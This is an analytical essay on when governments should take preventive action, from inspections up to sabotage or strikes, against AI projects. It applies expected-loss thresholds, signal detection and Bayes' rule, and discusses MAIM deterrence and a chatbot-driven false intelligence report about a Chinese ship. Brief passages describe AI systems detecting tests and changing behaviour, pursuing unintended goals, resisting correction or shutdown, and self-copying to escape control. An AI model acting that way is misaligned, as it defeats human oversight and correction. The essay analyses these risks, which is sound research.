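# Weighing false alarms against missed threats when deciding on preventive action against AI projects

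## The decision and its four possible outcomes

Preventive action against an AI project is any step that a government, a coalition of governments or an AI system acting for them takes to stop or slow the project before it has done harm. Such steps include inspections, legal orders, sabotage and military strikes. People who favor preventive action in some circumstances fear that a future AI system could cause an irreversible catastrophe, so that acting would be useless by the time there was proof. Critics reply that a government with incomplete evidence may start a war or wreck useful research over a project that would have hurt no one. Unless the evidence improves, a decider who tries harder to avoid missing threats will act on more false alarms, and vice versa.

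Most of the debate concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans, and superintelligence, which would far exceed humans at nearly all of them. The United States and China lead the field. The decision is hard in large part because both have nuclear weapons.

### What the decider can see

A government worried about a project abroad can rarely look at everything. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) compares this problem with the nuclear test ban talks of early 1963. Seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so a full ban needed on-site inspectors, who could also spy. Khrushchev had proposed three visits a year, while Washington wanted seven. Daley reads both numbers, neither of which came from a seismologist, as political judgments about how much remaining doubt a government should accept.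 The treaty the two sides signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

Some features of AI projects make them easier to inspect. Data centers and their power supplies are large and visible, an agreement could oblige operators to hand over usage logs, and suitable chips could certify cryptographically how their owners had used them. But Daley expects the old trade-off to return, since access good enough to reassure one side can expose the other's secrets. Computing logs can also show that somebody ran a very large training job, but not what the resulting system will do or how its owner will use it. Even the developers may not know how their system will behave. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that the most advanced systems can frequently tell when someone is testing them, and sometimes adapt their behavior.

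### The four outcomes

In the simplest case, a decision-maker either acts or leaves the project alone, and the project is either dangerous or harmless, which gives four possible outcomes.

| | The project is dangerous | The project is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **The decider acts** | Justified action: the decider prevents some or all of the catastrophe and pays the costs of acting | False alarm (false positive): the decider pays the costs of acting, perhaps including a war, and prevents nothing |
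| **The decider leaves it alone** | Missed threat (false negative): the catastrophe may go ahead | Justified restraint: the research continues and nobody pays for a conflict |

A recent case from outside AI development shows how a false alarm can begin. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) recounts a CNN report about an analyst at US Special Operations Command who, in spring 2026, used a large language model to write an intelligence report, which indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. The US military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. Biddle treats the episode as a near miss between nuclear powers. A faulty report about a data center could set off the same kind of preparations.

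A false alarm is harder to discover than a missed threat, which becomes apparent eventually, though perhaps too late to matter. Once a government shuts down a project, the project has no chance to prove harmless, so the false alarm may never come to light and the officials responsible can go on believing that they averted a disaster. A government could therefore act wrongly several times and learn little from it.

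The table simplifies real cases, in which danger comes in degrees, action may only delay a real threat, and the decider can sometimes wait and reassess. But it shows that the decider has to estimate how likely the project is to be dangerous and how good or bad each outcome would be. The values of the four outcomes determine the action threshold, which is the probability of danger above which acting has a better expected outcome than not acting.

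### Two meanings of "dangerous"

Rendall and colleagues distinguish three risks in an AI race: a rival may overtake one's own country, the race may end in war, and humanity may lose control of AI altogether. The decision itself can lead to war, so war belongs among its possible harms. When people call a project dangerous, they mean the other two risks, which writers on this subject often conflate.

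An AI that escapes human control threatens everybody, including its makers, even if it has no malice. Developers reward a system for doing what they want, largely without knowing why it does it. Many different goals can produce the same good behavior in training, so the system may end up pursuing one that nobody intended. More power and resources would help it reach almost any goal, and a shutdown would not, so a sufficiently capable AI would have reason to resist correction. People dispute how likely this is. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 review of the evidence by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that the risk is large or that there is none.

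An AI that stays under control can be dangerous because it does what its owner wants. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) discusses the possibility that powerful AI would give one state a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning that it could secure its preferred outcomes across all levers of power and keep that position indefinitely. Other governments might then fear for their countries' survival as independent states. Patell and Guest mean a threat to the existence of particular countries, which can differ from the threat to humanity as a whole that writers on AI often mean by "existential". It is unclear whether AI could confer such an advantage, since the leading state would also have to escape unacceptable retaliation from its rivals. But a government that believes in the threat may be tempted into preventive war even if the threat is not real, so a false alarm about dominance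 could be as bloody as a correct one.

Who loses depends on whether the real danger is loss of control or dominance by whoever builds the system. For a rival government the difference may hardly matter. Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that an American superintelligence that escaped control could disempower both the United States and China, which for China would be no better than American dominance. Beijing could reasonably count the two possibilities together, but a neutral country or anyone claiming to act for humanity could not. If control were lost, everyone might lose everything. Dominance shifts power from some people to others, with results that depend on who wins and how they behave, and an ally of the winner might welcome it. A coalition that mainly fears dominance therefore should not count human extinction as the loss it would prevent.

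The builder's interests also differ. A government has every reason to stop its project voluntarily if it comes to believe the project will escape its control, but has a reason to hurry if it comes to believe the project will bring it dominance.

Reassurance and deterrence also work differently in the two cases. The leading state can try to ease rivals' fear of dominance by promising restraint. Patell and Guest think such promises are hard to make credible, because the gains from breaking them could be enormous and because leaders and their aims change, though they see better prospects where rivals are unsure that dominance is possible or that the leading state wants it. Such promises do not reduce the danger of lost control, because that concern is not about the builder's intentions. Threatening the AI itself may not work either. Deterrence needs an adversary that weighs costs and changes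 course to avoid punishment, and *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that an uncontrolled AI able to copy itself and secure its own computing power may not respond in that way. Any action that relies on human control has to come before the AI escapes.

Technical progress can even reduce one danger while increasing the other. If engineers at a leading project found a reliable way to keep a superintelligence obedient, they would remove much of the danger to humanity, but they would also make the project more useful to a government seeking dominance. The engineers could then consider the project safe while a rival government considered it a threat.

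The distinction matters in a crisis too. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes exercises in which participants advised the US president on a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They favored incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI.

### Prevention, preemption and the range of actions

Strategists distinguish preemption, which is action against a threat that the decider believes is imminent, from prevention, which addresses a threat that may arise later. According to RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study for the US Air Force, a state preempts in order to strike first, and acts preventively in order to fight sooner rather than later, usually because it expects the balance of power to move against it. RAND's standard example of preemption is Israel's attack on Egypt at the start of the Six-Day War in 1967. Its examples of prevention are Israel's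 1981 raid on the Osirak nuclear facility in Iraq and the US-led invasion of Iraq in 2003. International law accepts truly preemptive attacks as self-defense but usually does not accept preventive ones. Politicians have blurred the distinction, as when the US National Security Strategy of 2002 used "preemption" for both.

By this standard most action against AI projects would be prevention, because a training run is not an attack and the harm the decider fears may be years away or may never come. The case would look different in an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their successors very quickly, because a rival might then believe it had almost no time left. Rendall and colleagues think states would be especially likely to risk nuclear war in that situation.

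In RAND's analysis, the appeal of striking first depends on how certain the threat is and how much better off the attacker would be than if it waited for the enemy to move. That comparison includes political as well as military effects. Israel decided against a preemptive attack on Egypt in October 1973 because the political damage would have outweighed considerable military benefits.

Most examples in the literature are military, but force is only the most extreme option. The mildest is to gather information by questioning a developer, sending inspectors or monitoring the developer's use of computing power. Legal orders come next. They can require tests, impose a delay or forbid a particular training run, but only where the government has jurisdiction. A state can respond to a foreign project with diplomatic pressure, then export controls and sanctions. The more severe options are covert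 sabotage, open cyberattacks and finally military strikes, which could lead to general war. A decider can apologize for a mistaken inspection, but the consequences of a mistaken missile strike may be irreversible, so whether to act is a separate question for each kind of action.

### The proposal for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang turned these questions into a strategy for great powers in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. Under MAIM, rivals respond to any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage. The paper uses both meanings of danger, arguing that the survival of other states is at risk if the leading state loses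 control of its AI, and also if it keeps control of a sufficiently powerful one.

As Delaney explains, readers have confused two conclusions here. One is a prediction that great powers will threaten or sabotage a rival that races to superintelligence, and that this will hold the rival back. The other is a recommendation that governments make this standoff more stable, because it offers the safest feasible path. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make clear in advance how their responses would escalate, and to be able to tell destabilizing projects from acceptable ones. They acknowledge that without such a distinction, a state might disable data centers that only run consumer services. This would be a false alarm, and the regime they propose carries that risk.

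Delaney puts rough numbers on the prediction, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He gives about 70 percent to China expecting near-total disempowerment, 60 percent to China then taking action that delays American AI by at least six months, and 60 percent to the United States then backing down. Their product is about 25 percent. The figures are one analyst's judgment, and multiplying them treats the steps as largely independent, but they help identify which steps a skeptic would dispute. Rendall and colleagues doubt the middle step because policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and because they find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. However, they also note that the United States did risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis.

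*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, restates the prediction as a threat to "preemptively sabotage" projects that states perceive as imminent threats to their survival. The original paper referred to preventive sabotage. The change matters because imminence is what outsiders would find hardest to establish. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that if AI projects became resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missile attack would remain, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable.

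Others have proposed allowing force solely out of fear of losing control of AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out a draft treaty that provides for "Protective Actions" against states that try to build superintelligence. The treaty would allow narrowly targeted airstrikes as a last resort, after diplomacy has failed, and the paper says that any use of force should end once the threat has gone. The option is meant partly to deter governments that wrongly expect superintelligence to benefit them. *Superpowers and AGI* (August 2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommends more conventional planning, in the form of a scenario exercise where American policymakers rehearse when and how they might block a Chinese AGI project.

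All these plans demand more of intelligence agencies than nuclear deterrence did. Mutual assured destruction relies on retaliation, so a state can wait until it is attacked before responding. MAIM, as *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* points out, relies on sabotage beforehand, and the saboteur has to judge from outside what a project is about to become. Delaney notes that AI development offers no clear red line, because a state can expand its computing capacity and training runs gradually. He also records the reply that an ambiguous line can still deter. Russia, for example, holds back even though it does not know exactly which incursion would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft. An ambiguous line may be enough for deterrence, but a government deciding whether to carry out its threat still needs to know where its own line is. *Promoting Stability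 on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that intelligence about the other side's progress would hardly be reliable enough to justify starting a war, in part because there is "no obvious threshold at which to launch an attack".

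## How costs set the probability at which action pays

A government that can roughly estimate its possible losses can calculate its action threshold, which is the probability of danger at which acting and leaving the project alone have the same expected loss. Expected loss is the average of the possible losses, weighted by how likely each one is.

### Deriving the threshold

Let p be the probability that the project is dangerous, and L the loss if a dangerous project goes ahead. Action may not work completely, so let e be its effectiveness, the fraction of L that it removes on average. C0 is the cost of acting against a harmless project, and C1 is the cost of acting against a dangerous one. These can differ because the owners of a dangerous project may fight harder to keep it, while stopping a harmless one loses whatever good it would have done. Leaving a harmless project alone counts as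 zero loss.

If the decider does nothing, the expected loss is pL. If the decider acts and the project was dangerous, a loss of (1 − e)L remains, on top of the cost C1. If the decider acts and the project was harmless, the loss is C0. Acting therefore pays when

pL > p[(1 − e)L + C1] + (1 − p)C0

which simplifies to

p(eL − C1) > (1 − p)C0.

The left side is the net gain from acting against a real danger, multiplied by the probability that the danger is real. The right side is the cost of a false alarm, multiplied by the probability that there is no danger. Solving for p gives the action threshold:

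p* = C0 / (C0 + eL − C1)

When action costs the same amount C in both cases, this becomes C/(eL).

Suppose a government is considering a missile strike on a foreign data center. To use invented numbers, it sets the loss from an unstopped dangerous project at 100, the cost of the strike at 20 whether or not the project is dangerous, and the effectiveness of the strike at 0.6. The threshold is 20/(0.6 × 100), or 33 percent. At a 20 percent probability of danger, the expected loss is 20 if the government leaves the project alone and 28 if it strikes, so it should hold back. At 50 percent, the expected losses are 50 and 40, so it should strike. The units do not matter, since multiplying every loss and cost by ten would not change the threshold.

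### Changing the inputs

| | L | C0 | C1 | e | Action threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 100 | 20 | 20 | 0.6 | 33% |
| Greater loss | 200 | 20 | 20 | 0.6 | 17% |
| Cheaper action | 100 | 10 | 10 | 0.6 | 17% |
| Less effective action | 100 | 20 | 20 | 0.3 | 67% |
| Harmless project costlier to stop | 100 | 40 | 20 | 0.6 | 50% |
| Dangerous project costlier to stop | 100 | 20 | 40 | 0.6 | 50% |
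| Cheap action that always works | 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1% |
| Action that costs more than it saves | 100 | 20 | 70 | 0.6 | None |

When the two costs are equal, doubling the cost of action has the same effect as halving its effectiveness or halving the loss. Overestimating a strike's effectiveness by a factor of two is therefore as large a mistake as overestimating the loss from the catastrophe by the same factor.

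A threshold of 1 percent is reasonable for an action that always works and costs a hundredth of the loss. An inspection might cost roughly that little, but it probably wouldn't come close to always working. The strike in the example would have a 1 percent threshold only if the loss were about 3,300 instead of 100. An unlimited loss would lower the threshold to zero, which is a problem for the one percent doctrine.

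In the last row, the strike would save 60 and cost 70 if the project were dangerous, so even certainty of the danger would not justify it. The formula gives a threshold of 200 percent, and for higher values of C1 it gives a negative number, which readers could mistake for permission to strike at any probability. Similarly, in medicine, Kaivanto and Steel (2019) point out in *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values* that little may be lost by failing to diagnose a disease that has no effective treatment, however severe it is.

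A decider will often be unsure how large the loss would be, and should then average the possible losses and calculate one threshold from that average. If the loss is equally likely to be 50 or 150, the average is 100 and the threshold stays at 33 percent. Calculating a threshold for each loss (67 and 22 percent) and averaging those would give 44 percent, which is too high. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, found a similar effect in the example of someone choosing each morning whether to cycle to work or drive. The best cutoff for the average cost of getting caught in the rain differed from the average of the best cutoffs for light and heavy rain.

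### The same rule in medicine

Doctors often have to treat a patient before they know what is wrong. Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out the probability of disease at which treatment becomes worthwhile, first in 1975 and then in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) sets out the derivation. The net benefit B is how much better off a sick patient is with treatment than without it, and the net harm H is how much worse off a healthy patient is with it. Treatment is worthwhile when the probability of disease is above 1/(1 + B/H). Substituting eL − C1 for B and C0 for H gives the threshold for acting against an AI project.

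Djulbegovic and colleagues also give a version in which the threshold is the harm of treatment divided by the treatment's effectiveness times the severity of the disease. This is the same as C/(eL), except that they multiply the harm by a weight for how much the patient minds it compared with the disease. Felder and Mayrhofer (2017), in *Threshold analysis in the presence of both the diagnostic and the therapeutic risk*, also extend the original model to treatments that sometimes fail. The 1980 paper has a second threshold because a doctor can order a test before deciding whether to treat. A government can sometimes do the same before deciding whether to act.

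Doctors have not used the model much. According to Djulbegovic and colleagues, its thresholds have typically looked implausibly far from the ones doctors use. They attribute part of the gap to misuse of the model. One such mistake, which is also easy to make when assessing AI projects, is to define a disease by the event that the treatment should prevent. The chance of that event can then be counted twice, once in the probability and again in the loss.

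Suppose a project has a 60 percent chance of producing an AI with goals that nobody intended, and half of such AIs would cause the catastrophe. The government can multiply the 60 percent chance of such an AI by its average loss of 50, or the 30 percent chance of catastrophe by the full loss of 100. Both give an expected loss of 30. A strike would cost 20 and remove 18 of that loss, so it is not quite worthwhile. But if the government multiplies 30 percent by 50, it halves the expected loss, and if it multiplies 60 percent by 100, it doubles it. Two officials may therefore disagree about a strike only because one calls any AI with unintended goals "dangerous" and the other uses the word only for an AI that would cause the catastrophe.

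### The criterion and the trade-off curve

The formula starts from a probability, but governments receive evidence of varying strength, and someone has to decide how much is enough to justify action. Signal detection theory addresses that problem. It grew out of military work on spotting aircraft by radar, and McClelland (2011) recommends it to intelligence agencies in *Use of Signal Detection Theory as a Tool for Enhancing Performance*, a chapter in a US National Research Council volume.

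Suppose analysts could reduce everything they know about a project to one score, and that dangerous projects tended to score higher. Some harmless projects would still score high and some dangerous ones low. Scurich (2022), in a report on screening people for homeland security, says that the scores of dangerous and harmless individuals will overlap however accurate the algorithm is. The decider must therefore choose a criterion, the score above which to act. The hit rate is the share of dangerous projects that score above the criterion, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless projects that do.

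Kaivanto and Steel illustrate the choice with two bell curves whose averages lie two standard deviations apart. A criterion halfway between the averages gives a hit rate of 84 percent and a false-alarm rate of 16 percent. Lowering the criterion until the hit rate is 99 percent raises the false-alarm rate to 69 percent. Raising it until only 1 percent of harmless cases set off an alarm cuts the hit rate to 31 percent. A graph of all such pairs is a trade-off curve, also called a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve.

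The costs determine which point on the curve is best. The inequality derived above can also be written in terms of odds, as

p/(1 − p) > C0/(eL − C1).

In the running example the right side is 20/40, so the strike pays when the odds of danger are better than 1 to 2. Evidence changes the odds through its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable that evidence would be if the project were dangerous than if it were harmless. The odds after the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. The decider should therefore act when

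likelihood ratio > (odds against danger before the evidence) × C0/(eL − C1).

*Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) gives an equivalent formula and credits it to 1954 work on signal detection by Peterson, Birdsall and Fox. If one project in ten of this kind is dangerous, the odds against danger start at 9 to 1, and the strike is justified only by evidence with a likelihood ratio above 4.5. The table below applies the rule to Kaivanto and Steel's pair of bell curves for strikes of different cost.

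| Cost of the strike | Action threshold | Likelihood ratio needed | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17% | 1.8 | 76% | 10% |
| 20 | 33% | 4.5 | 60% | 4% |
| 40 | 67% | 18 | 33% | 0.7% |

The evidence is equally good in all three rows. A government that would lose less by striking misses fewer dangerous projects only because it accepts more false alarms.

McClelland suspects that a well-publicized mistake of one kind shifts the criterion toward the opposite mistake. In May 1987 an Iraqi fighter fired two missiles into the USS *Stark*, whose crew had tracked the plane without judging it hostile, and killed 37 sailors. The following year the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew had mistaken for a fighter, killing all 290 people aboard. McClelland thinks the first disaster probably made American commanders in the Gulf readier to risk a false alarm,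 and he sees the same pattern in the false alarm over Iraqi weapons that followed the missed attacks of September 11, 2001. Experiments show that people move their criterion when the costs of the two errors change, but these two pairs of cases cannot prove McClelland's explanation, since each of the later mistakes had other possible causes.

Only better evidence can reduce both kinds of error. If the averages of the two bell curves were three standard deviations apart instead of two, a criterion halfway between them would give a hit rate of 93 percent and a false-alarm rate of 7 percent. But Kaivanto and Steel show that when very poor evidence improves, a decider who minimizes expected cost may at first make more errors of one kind. A government that thinks danger unlikely and has worthless intelligence will never strike, so it will never hit a harmless project. Once its intelligence becomes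 slightly informative, it will start to act on some of it, and a few of those strikes will be mistakes.

A criterion that suits one action can be badly wrong for another. Swets and colleagues describe HIV tests whose cutoffs were set when laboratories used them to screen donated blood. A false positive there wastes only a pint of blood, but nobody changed the cutoffs when doctors began using the tests to diagnose people. An intelligence agency might draw up a list of foreign projects to watch, using a low criterion because watching a harmless project wastes little effort. The government would repeat the mistake if it later chose targets from that list.

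### Capping one error instead of pricing both

Some decision-makers will be unable or unwilling to say how bad each error would be. The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson suggested in 1933 that they instead set the highest tolerable rate for one error and then make the other as rare as possible. Neyman and Pearson proved that the best rule within that limit is again to act when the likelihood ratio exceeds some value. Their method therefore differs from the cost-based one in how the decision-maker chooses that value.

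Swets and colleagues think a cap on the false-alarm rate is suitable when someone can say that, for example, 10 percent is acceptable and anything higher is intolerable. People may find setting a cap easier than naming costs. *Hierarchical Neyman-Pearson Classification for Prioritizing Severe Disease Categories in COVID-19 Patient Data* (2022) argues that in medicine, the costs of different errors can be harder to interpret and choose than an upper limit on an error rate. Coalition members who disagree about how bad an AI catastrophe would be might still agree on how often they are prepared to attack a harmless project.

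A cap on the false-alarm rate also requires less knowledge than the cost-based rule. Analysts can estimate the false-alarm rate just by testing their method on the many projects they know are harmless. The cost-based rule requires the share of projects that are dangerous, and for superintelligence there is no record of past cases from which to calculate it.

But a cap on false alarms still implies relative costs for the two errors, even though it leaves them unstated. With the bell curves from the example, a cap of 1 percent lets the government catch 37 percent of dangerous projects, compared with 60 percent under the cost-based rule. If one project in ten is dangerous, the cap amounts to striking only when the probability of danger exceeds 61 percent, as if the strike cost 37 instead of 20. If one in a hundred is dangerous, the same cap amounts to striking at 13 percent, far below the 33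 percent threshold that the costs support. Kaivanto and Steel make this point about the convention in many sciences of accepting a 5 percent chance of a false positive, which minimizes expected cost only for particular combinations of error costs and base rates.

A low false-alarm rate can still allow many mistaken strikes. If intelligence agencies review a thousand harmless projects, a 1 percent cap on that rate permits about ten. A government that regards even one mistaken strike as a disaster should limit the expected number of them, which also depends on how many projects it examines.

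### How the labels can flip

Worley (2019), in *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment*, advises researchers to prefer false negatives to false positives. The advice concerns research on alignment, the problem of building AI that acts in line with human interests, and the claim under test is that a given research program will succeed. A false positive means pursuing a program that unexpectedly fails, perhaps with catastrophic results, while a false negative means ignoring a program that would have worked, which delays progress. When the claim under test is instead that a project is dangerous, the error Worley most wants to avoid is a missed threat, which is a false negative. The advice therefore shouldn't be read as a reason to leave suspicious AI projects alone.

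The advice suits decisions about research programs better than it would suit a decision about a strike, even with the labels corrected. Worley assumes that the results of building AGI will cluster around complete success and existential catastrophe, and that losing time matters little by comparison. Wrongly dropping a research program does not start a war, so that error does fairly little harm. A strike on a harmless project may do much more. Worley's preference also holds only if all else is equal, which is not so in one of the paper's two worked cases. In that case, Worley recommends assuming that future AGI will be conscious, despite the greater risk of false positives, because the safer assumption seems unlikely to lead to successful alignment at all.

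Which error people call positive can matter a great deal under a cap, because the decider has to choose which error to limit. It doesn't matter under the cost-based rule, where each of the four outcomes keeps its own loss. *How to Control the Error Rates of Binary Classifiers* (2020) describes the Neyman-Pearson method with the cap on false negatives, on the principle that the cap belongs on the more severe error. Suppose a government assumes that projects are harmless until it has evidence against them, and allows a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. With the bell curves from the example, it would miss 63 percent of the dangerous projects. If it instead assumes that projects are dangerous until their owners show otherwise, and allows itself to miss 1 percent of the dangerous ones, it would act against 63 percent of the harmless ones. Even with the same evidence, the burden of proof can therefore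 largely determine the decision before anyone examines a particular project.

### Whether the losses fit on one scale

Some people will reject this arithmetic outright. The possible losses include deaths in a war, useful research that never happens, the independence of whole countries and perhaps the end of humanity, and it is far from obvious that anyone can measure all of these on one scale.

When action costs the same whether or not the threat is real, the formula requires only the action's effectiveness and the ratio of its cost to the loss. Swets and colleagues likewise say that a decision-maker who cannot estimate the separate costs and benefits can use their ratio instead.

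Defenders of the method also reply that every decision implies something about this ratio, even if the decider hasn't thought about it. Herzog (2016), in *Misses vs. False Alarms in High-Stakes Decisions*, says that people making medical decisions face the trade-off "knowingly or unknowingly" and are often unaware of the ratio of benefits to harms that their decisions imply. If a government launches a strike with an effectiveness of 0.6 when it puts the probability of danger at 20 percent, it is acting as though the catastrophe would be more than about 8.3 times as bad as the strike. If it refuses to launch the same strike at 50 percent, it is acting as though the catastrophe would be less than about 3.3 times as bad. These ratios are incompatible, so a government that made both decisions would need to explain the difference to its citizens.

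Kaivanto and Steel call this kind of inference reverse engineering. They caution that the implied values are those that would justify a threshold, while the people who chose it may have acted from habit or convenience. Someone who finds two outcomes impossible to compare can also object that choosing one does not mean judging it better. The reply therefore does not prove that a correct ratio exists, but outsiders can use it to check whether a government's decisions are consistent with each other and with its public reasons.

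Attempts to value the outcomes on one scale have produced results that are usable but open to argument. Kaivanto and Steel cite a 1991 study of lead poisoning that priced a missed case at $6,159, a detected one at $4,361, a false alarm at $168 and a correct all-clear at $63. Those prices imply a threshold of about 5.5 percent. They also cite a 1971 study of tuberculosis that used physicians' attitudes to value right and wrong diagnoses. It put the net harm of a false alarm at a four-hundredth of the net benefit of finding a real case. These values reflected what a correct diagnosis was worth to the patient and society, but also to the doctor's self-esteem and reputation. Officials who decide on a strike have reputations too, so a ratio inferred from their behavior may partly reflect fear of blame.

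If nobody states the ratio, everyone may apply a different one. In the 1970s the US Air Force took 149 metal specimens to 17 bases and asked technicians to find the cracks in them. Swets and colleagues report that the technicians' false-alarm rates ranged from zero to almost 100 percent. Some technicians were better at the job than others, but the spread also showed that nobody was controlling how much evidence a technician needed before reporting a crack.

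A government or coalition that cannot agree on one ratio may still agree on a range. If its members put the cost of a strike at between a tenth and three tenths of the loss, and its effectiveness at 0.6, the threshold for striking lies between 17 and 50 percent. They can then agree to hold back when the probability of danger is 10 percent and to strike when it is 60 percent, even if they disagree about values, but at 30 percent they would have to settle that disagreement first.

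## How warning signs become a probability of danger

A government that has set a threshold of 33 percent for a missile strike still has to estimate how likely a particular project is to be dangerous. Its analysts will have warning signs, such as a large order of chips, an intercepted message or a group of scientists who stop publishing. Bayes' rule is the standard way to turn such signs into a probability. The result depends on how reliable the sign is and on how common dangerous projects were to begin with, a factor people tend to forget.

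### From one alarm to a probability

Suppose a country's intelligence agencies watch 100 foreign AI projects, 2 of which are dangerous, so the base rate is 2 percent. Their warning method flags 90 percent of dangerous projects (the hit rate) and 10 percent of harmless ones (the false-alarm rate). On average, it will flag 1.8 of the 2 dangerous projects and 9.8 of the 98 harmless ones, for a total of 11.6 alarms. Only 1.8 of those alarms are real, so a flagged project has a 15.5 percent chance of being dangerous.

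Bayes' rule puts the same calculation into a formula. If p is the base rate, h the hit rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

probability of danger after an alarm = hp / [hp + f(1 − p)]

In the example this is 0.018/(0.018 + 0.098), which is again 15.5 percent.

At that probability, the strike in the running example would be a mistake, because the government's expected loss is about 26 if it strikes and 15.5 if it leaves the project alone. But an official who heard only that the method catches 90 percent of dangerous projects might assume that a flagged project was 90 percent likely to be dangerous, and order the strike.

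The alarm is still useful because it raises the probability of danger to almost eight times what it was before, which could justify a less drastic step such as an inspection. If the method raises no alarm, the probability of danger falls to about 0.2 percent.

Odds make it easier to add more evidence. The odds of danger start at 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. An alarm is nine times as likely for a dangerous project as for a harmless one, so its likelihood ratio is 9, and multiplying by it raises the odds to 9 to 49. Suppose a second method with the same error rates also flags the project, and its errors are independent of the first method's. The odds rise to 81 to 49, a probability of about 62 percent, and the expected benefit of a strike now exceeds its expected harm.

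A government that waits for both methods to agree, rather than relying on one, will attack about 1 percent of harmless projects instead of 10 percent. But it will miss 19 percent of dangerous projects instead of 10 percent.

If the other method finds nothing, that result exactly cancels the alarm and the probability returns to 2 percent. Decision-makers therefore need to hear about searches that found nothing. With ten independent methods of this quality, a harmless project has a 65 percent chance of setting off at least one alarm. A government that knew only that at least one of the ten methods had raised an alarm should put the probability of danger at 3 percent, just above the base rate.

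### Alarms that share a source

The increase from 15.5 to 62 percent depends on the two methods' errors being independent. In practice, two agencies may have bought the same satellite images, heard from the same informant, or made the same assumption that anyone who hoards chips is building superintelligence.

Suppose the second method sometimes repeats the first method's result and otherwise works independently. If it repeats the result half the time, two alarms give a probability of danger of 24 percent, which is too low to justify a strike. If it always repeats the result, the probability stays at 15.5 percent no matter how many reports the government receives. A strike is no longer worthwhile once the second method repeats the first more than about 27 percent of the time.

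To find out how often both methods raise a false alarm about the same project, the agencies would have to test them on the same set of harmless projects. Separate tests would show a hit rate of 90 percent and a false-alarm rate of 10 percent for each method, no matter how often their false alarms coincided.

On November 9, 1979, screens at the North American air defense headquarters, the Pentagon and a backup command post all showed a massive Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live warning system. The screens matched because they were displaying the same false data. The satellites and radars did not depend on that data and detected no missiles, so officers dismissed the alarm within minutes, although fighter planes had already taken off.

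On September 26, 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported the launch of one American missile and then four more. The system had mistaken sunlight reflecting off clouds for launches. Since all five alarms came from the same system, the last four added much less evidence than four independent alarms would have. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a malfunction. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. In terms of Bayes' rule, the warning had a low likelihood ratio because a real attack would rarely produce a warning of only five missiles.

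Both cases ended well partly because the officers could check the warnings against other evidence. Missiles in flight show up on radar, and if none arrive within about half an hour, the alarm was false. A government worried about an AI project has no instrument that detects danger directly, and it may wait years to learn whether the danger was real.

### The report about a Chinese ship

A false report in spring 2026 that a Chinese ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program shows how a single source can look like several. The report circulated across the US military during the war with Iran, and Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN on September 18 in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarizes how the report came about. A Special Operations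 Command analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then had AI rewrite the answer in the usual format of a military intelligence report.

Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and military aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and called off the operation. In the judgment of one of CNN's four anonymous sources, the report "almost started a war". CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying.

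Rewriting the chatbot's answer as a formal report added no evidence, but it probably made readers trust the answer more. Officers who recognized the format could reasonably have assumed that analysts had checked the claim against its sources. They would then have given it the likelihood ratio of a vetted report instead of the lower one appropriate for an unchecked chatbot answer. Few ships carry nuclear weapons components, so even a fairly reliable report should have left them with considerable doubt.

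One case is not enough to estimate how often such errors happen. Calculating a false-alarm rate would require counting all the harmless ships that analysts examined with chatbots, and the public knows about one mistake. The military may not know the rate either. According to Schuler, different parts of the armed forces and intelligence agencies use different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying the systems' output.

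The same thing could happen with a report on a data center. An analyst might ask a chatbot to combine procurement records, satellite images and intercepted messages, then pass on its conclusion as though three kinds of evidence had independently pointed to danger. If the chatbot misread one of them and interpreted the others to fit, the government would have only one piece of evidence, and it would be unreliable.

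### A base rate that nobody knows

The worked example assumes that 2 of the 100 projects are dangerous, but no government knows the real number. The table shows how much the probability that a flagged project is dangerous changes with the base rate, for methods with a 90 percent hit rate and a 10 percent false-alarm rate.

| Base rate | After one alarm | After two alarms, half overlapping | After two independent alarms |
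|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 1.5% | 7.5% |
| 1% | 8% | 14% | 45% |
| 2% | 15.5% | 24% | 62% |
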